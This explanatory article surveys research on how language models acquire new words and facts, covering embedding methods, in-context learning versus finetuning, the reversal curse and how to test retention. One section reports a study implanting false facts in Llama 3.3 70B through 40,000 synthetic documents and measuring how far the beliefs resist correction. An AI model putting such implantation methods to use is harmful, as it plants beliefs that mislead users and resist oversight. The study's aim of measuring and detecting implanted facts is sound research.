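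A test can show that a model has stored a word's meaning only if the prompt contains neither the definition nor examples. WinoDict, SLANG and Minnow's tests all keep this information in the prompt, so they measure how well a model uses it. CoLLEGe's main scores and the gap scores of Hewitt and colleagues come from prompts without examples, so those models could rely only on the embedding.

Learning a word from examples in the prompt isn't always easier for a model than learning it through training. When Hewitt and colleagues put ten training examples in the prompt instead of training an embedding, Gemini 2.5 Pro did quite well, but Gemma-3-4B did far worse than it had with trained embeddings, which had learned from far more examples. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that open models can represent a new meaning given in the prompt but still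 struggle to use it in simple tasks, and that even the strongest reasoning models were unreliable.

### CoLLEGe with and without the examples

Teehan and colleagues ran their tests with and without the examples, so we can compare how well a model does when it has stored a word's meaning in the embedding and when it can read the meaning from the examples. The chance figures represent a random embedding without examples, because such a token carries no information about the word's meaning.

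| Test | Embedding | No examples in prompt | Four examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRE blanks | random | 8.1% (chance) | 21.8% |
| GRE blanks | CoLLEGe | 44.5% | 33.6% |
| Slang | random | 25% (chance) | 53.8% |
| Slang | CoLLEGe | 60.0% | 69.8% |

On slang, the stored embedding alone scores 35 points above chance, the tweets in the prompt alone score 29, and the two together score 45. The gains overlap because both come from the same four tweets. Definitions also improved a little with the example in the prompt, from 16.5 to 18.0 on ROUGE-L. On the GRE questions, however, adding the examples lowered CoLLEGe's score by 11 points.

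Teehan and colleagues suspect that the GRE score fell because the generator's training data contained no instruction-tuning examples, in which a model carries out a task set in the prompt. But the slang scores rose with the same generator, so the cause is probably something particular to the GRE questions.

One possible explanation for the loss is the length of the prompt. The loss grew with the number of examples, from 0.7 points with one to 7.5 with two, 7.9 with three and 10.9 with four. When the prompt has four examples for each of five or six options, LLaMA has to process more than 20 sentences unrelated to Mary's reunion. For slang, it needs only the four tweets for the term it is scoring.

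If the GRE prompt instead holds only the examples *E*<sub>w</sub> of the option *w* being scored, a different problem arises. The log probability of the completed sentence becomes

$$\log P(a \mid E_w) + \log P(w \mid a, E_w) + \log P(b \mid a, w, E_w)$$

where *a* is the text before the blank and *b* the text after it. Without examples, the first term was the same for every option. Now an option gains if its example sentences happen to mention classmates, because they make the opening about Mary's classmates more probable. In the slang test, a match in topic usually points to the right answer. Leaving out the first term would remove this bias.

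The loss of 10.9 points is about five of the 44 questions, so part of it may be chance. A version of CoLLEGe trained only on passages that contain the new token improved instead, from 28.9% to 35.0%, when its one example was in the prompt.

When the same sentences are in context, CoLLEGe's embedding beats the random one on both tests, so it carries useful information. This doesn't show that storing a meaning works better than reading it from the sentences, because the random embedding itself hurts performance.

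### Training a description into the model

An embedding is a small part of a model. Researchers can also train all the parameters on a description, and their early results were discouraging. Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?*, trained models on a one-sentence definition of something new, such as a television series or a wildfire, and then asked about things the definition implied. After learning that *Dracula* is a horror serial, for instance, a model had to complete "Dracula makes me feel ___" with *scared* rather than *athletic*. They asked 170 questions of this kind:

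| Model | Before | After training on the definition | Definition in prompt instead | Other entities after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 34.1% | 57.7% | 60.0% | 18.3% |
| T5 Large | 42.9% | 64.7% | 73.5% | 38.2% |
| GPT2-XL | 32.9% | 62.9% | 64.1% | 24.1% |

Training looks almost as good as the prompt here. But in 92 of the 170 questions the answer appears in the definition, so the model may only have learned to repeat it. (*Dracula* is hardly a new name either.) On 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, where the definition contained the answer only 29 times, training barely helped. Onoe and colleagues measured this by perplexity:

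$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(w_t \mid \text{context})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 39 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 39 equally likely tokens. GPT-Neo's perplexity started at 38.8. Training on the definition lowered it to 36.8, and putting the definition in the prompt lowered it to 22.5. A random definition of something else raised it to 55.1, so the gain came from the right definition.

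The last column of the table shows a side effect of training. Before training, each model scored the same on questions about other entities as on the main questions. Training lowered each model's score on the questions about other entities, and GPT-Neo's fell by almost half. The model had probably begun giving the new entity's answers to questions about similar things.

These models are tiny by current standards. *New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) found a similar gap in larger ones, using 75 invented news items that include new terms. One item defines the "addiplication" of *x* and *y* as (*x* + *y*) · *y*, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. With the item in the prompt, Qwen2.5 models of 3 billion parameters or more answered most questions correctly. After training on the item alone, they did poorly.

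Models learned best when they wrote their own questions and answers about each item with the item in view, and then trained on these without it. In mathematics and coding, the larger models then scored almost as well as they did with the item in the prompt. But when Park, Zhang and Tanaka left the item in front of the questions during training, the models learned almost nothing. The item makes the answer easy to predict, so there is little error to learn from. This matters for new words because a textbook often defines a term and then uses it for the rest of the chapter.

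### Learning in one direction

A pupil who has learned that a trunnick is the puddle a wet umbrella leaves can usually also name the puddle. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed that a model may not be able to. They trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", each in 30 wordings that kept the same order. Then they asked new questions in both directions:

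| Order in training | Same direction | Reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower partly because a description is harder to match exactly than a name. In the reverse direction, the right name was no more probable than a random one. Neither a larger dataset nor adding other facts in both orders helped. Models could easily reverse the fact when it was in the prompt.

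Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. It could name the celebrity child from the parents it had identified only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. This is weaker evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

The failure persists in newer models under ordinary training, but changes to training can reduce it. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) reduced it by adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained Gemma-3 4B to restore sentences from copies with parts blanked out. Its accuracy on reversed facts rose from near zero to 45.0% for invented celebrities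 and 16.7% for statements about nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Accuracy fell back to zero when they never blanked out the name that came first in the sentence, so that the model never practised producing it.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the model's internal vectors for a fact and its reverse. The two were far apart when measured by cosine, and a simple classifier couldn't tell such a pair from two unrelated facts. They conclude that the model probably stores the two directions as separate entries, though their tests could have missed a more complicated link. So correct answers in both directions don't prove that a model has a single concept behind them. That may not matter to someone who only needs the model to use the word.

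### The same facts in the prompt and in training

In these experiments the prompt usually held one fact, while training covered many. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made a fairer comparison by putting whole training sets, or large parts of them, in Gemini 1.5 Flash's prompt. On the invented celebrities, the model scored almost perfectly with the facts in the prompt and close to zero after training. Guessing among the four names would have scored 25%, but the trained model did worse because it always preferred names it had practised producing. A multiple-choice test of a newly taught word therefore needs wrong options that the model has practised producing as often as the right one.

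Their largest dataset comes closer to testing whether a model can learn a vocabulary. It describes 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words for all the nouns, verbs and adjectives. *Gruds* are dogs, *abmes* are mammals and *rony* means warm-blooded, so a model told that gruds are abmes and abmes are rony should infer that gruds are rony. Putting the facts in the prompt again worked better than training on them, especially for such inferences and for reversals. But this time training alone did better than chance on reversals, perhaps because other facts about the same animals supported the answer. Both methods did badly when the model knew only which larger category something belonged to and had to infer the rest.

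Lampinen and colleagues closed much of the gap by having a model write rephrasings, reversals and consequences of the facts, and training on those as well. The trained model often outperformed the one with the facts in its prompt. This is a good way to teach, but it complicates testing. If the added text says that gruds are rony, a correct answer no longer shows that the model inferred it, so a tester has to search that text for the answers first. The study used only one model, and nonsense words may have made the long prompts harder for it to use.

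*Latent learning* (2025) suggests that a separate memory of individual experiences could make stored knowledge more flexible. Such a memory would make it harder to tell what a model has stored from what it is reading. An assistant that looks up its notes on *trunnick* and adds them to its prompt will pass a test in a new conversation. A tester who wants to know what the model itself has stored needs to turn the notes off.

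### How firmly an implanted fact holds

A model may give the right answer until someone questions it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B to see how deeply each one took hold. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. They compared a persuasive prompt, a direct edit of the parameters, and training on 40,000 invented documents consistent with the fact, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

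The researchers asked for work that depended indirectly on the false fact, such as code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting the model with the fact and training it on documents both affected these answers, while the direct edit mostly failed. The researchers then told the model to distrust what it had learned, or had another model argue with it for four rounds. The prompted model often stopped relying on the false fact, but the model trained on documents usually continued to use it.

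The documents worked less well for absurd claims. A model trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but marked it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. Slocum and colleagues also trained classifiers on the model's internal vectors, and these classifiers could distinguish most of the implanted facts from true ones, failing only on the most plausible.

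### Why words are different from facts

These results apply only partly to words. A false fact has to displace what the model already knows, but nothing in the training data contradicts the definition of *trunnick*. The definition is more like the recent events in the study by Slocum and colleagues, which were among the easiest facts to implant. Slocum and colleagues also needed 40,000 documents per fact, whereas CoLLEGe builds a usable embedding from one sentence.

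Familiar words with new meanings, such as *ice* for a petrol car in a charging space, are a closer match to false facts. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, asked three models about passages that rely on a specially defined term, with and without the definition. The models made the most errors on words that the source had redefined. Supplying the definition corrected most errors on invented questions but only about half of those on real contracts. So a model that answers wrongly about *ice* without the definition may not have stored the new meaning, or it might have answered wrongly even with the definition.

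*From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) separates these cases using two sets of questions, one for knowledge the model lacks and one for beliefs it has to replace. In the second set, it also checks whether the old belief returns. A test of *ice* could likewise count how often the model goes back to the old meaning, frozen water.

The reversal curse may also be weaker for words taught by example. Sentences like "Daphne Barrington is the director" always put the name first, but "She mopped up the trunnick before anyone could slip on it" has clues on both sides of the new word. Training on this sentence trains a model to predict *trunnick* from "mopped up" and "slip" from *trunnick*. A model that learns only from "A trunnick is the puddle a wet umbrella leaves indoors" is more likely to show the reversal curse.

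### Testing for lasting knowledge

A test of whether a model has kept a new word needs at least five checks:

| Check | Example |
|---|---|
| No examples in the prompt | What is a trunnick? |
| Both directions | What do you call the puddle that a wet umbrella leaves indoors? |
| Inferences never stated in training | Would you expect more trunnicks in a dry July or a rainy November? |
| A delay filled with other learning | The same questions after the model has learned 100 other words |
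| Old words unchanged | Is a puddle in the road a trunnick? |

The first three need a comparison in which the definition is in the prompt. If the model still gets the November question wrong, the problem is inference rather than storage. A familiar word is another useful comparison. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains one embedding on an article about the Eiffel Tower and another on an article about an invented "Austral Tower", then asks for summaries, jokes and analogies about each. If a model can joke about the Eiffel Tower but not the Austral Tower, we know it can handle the task.

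The delay matters because time alone does nothing to a model. Its parameters change only when someone trains it further, so the tester has to supply the other learning. Onoe and colleagues went back to the original model before teaching each new entity, so no entity had to survive the next one. A tester could instead teach the words in sequence and compute the share that remains:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{S_{\text{later}} - S_{\text{untaught}}}{S_{\text{soon after}} - S_{\text{untaught}}}$$

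If a model scores 25% on a word before learning it, 65% soon afterwards and 45% after learning 100 more words, it has kept half of its 40-point gain. With CoLLEGe, the embedding of *trunnick* would stay the same as other words are added, but every new output embedding competes with it when the model predicts the next token. Further training of LLaMA itself could also leave the old embedding poorly matched to the model's new weights.

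The questions about old words should cover words close in meaning to the new one. *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026) teaches a small model 1,125 facts about 200 invented entities and uses three sets of mathematics competition problems to measure the effect on its older abilities. Those problems would reveal general damage, but they would not show whether a model had started to call every puddle a trunnick.
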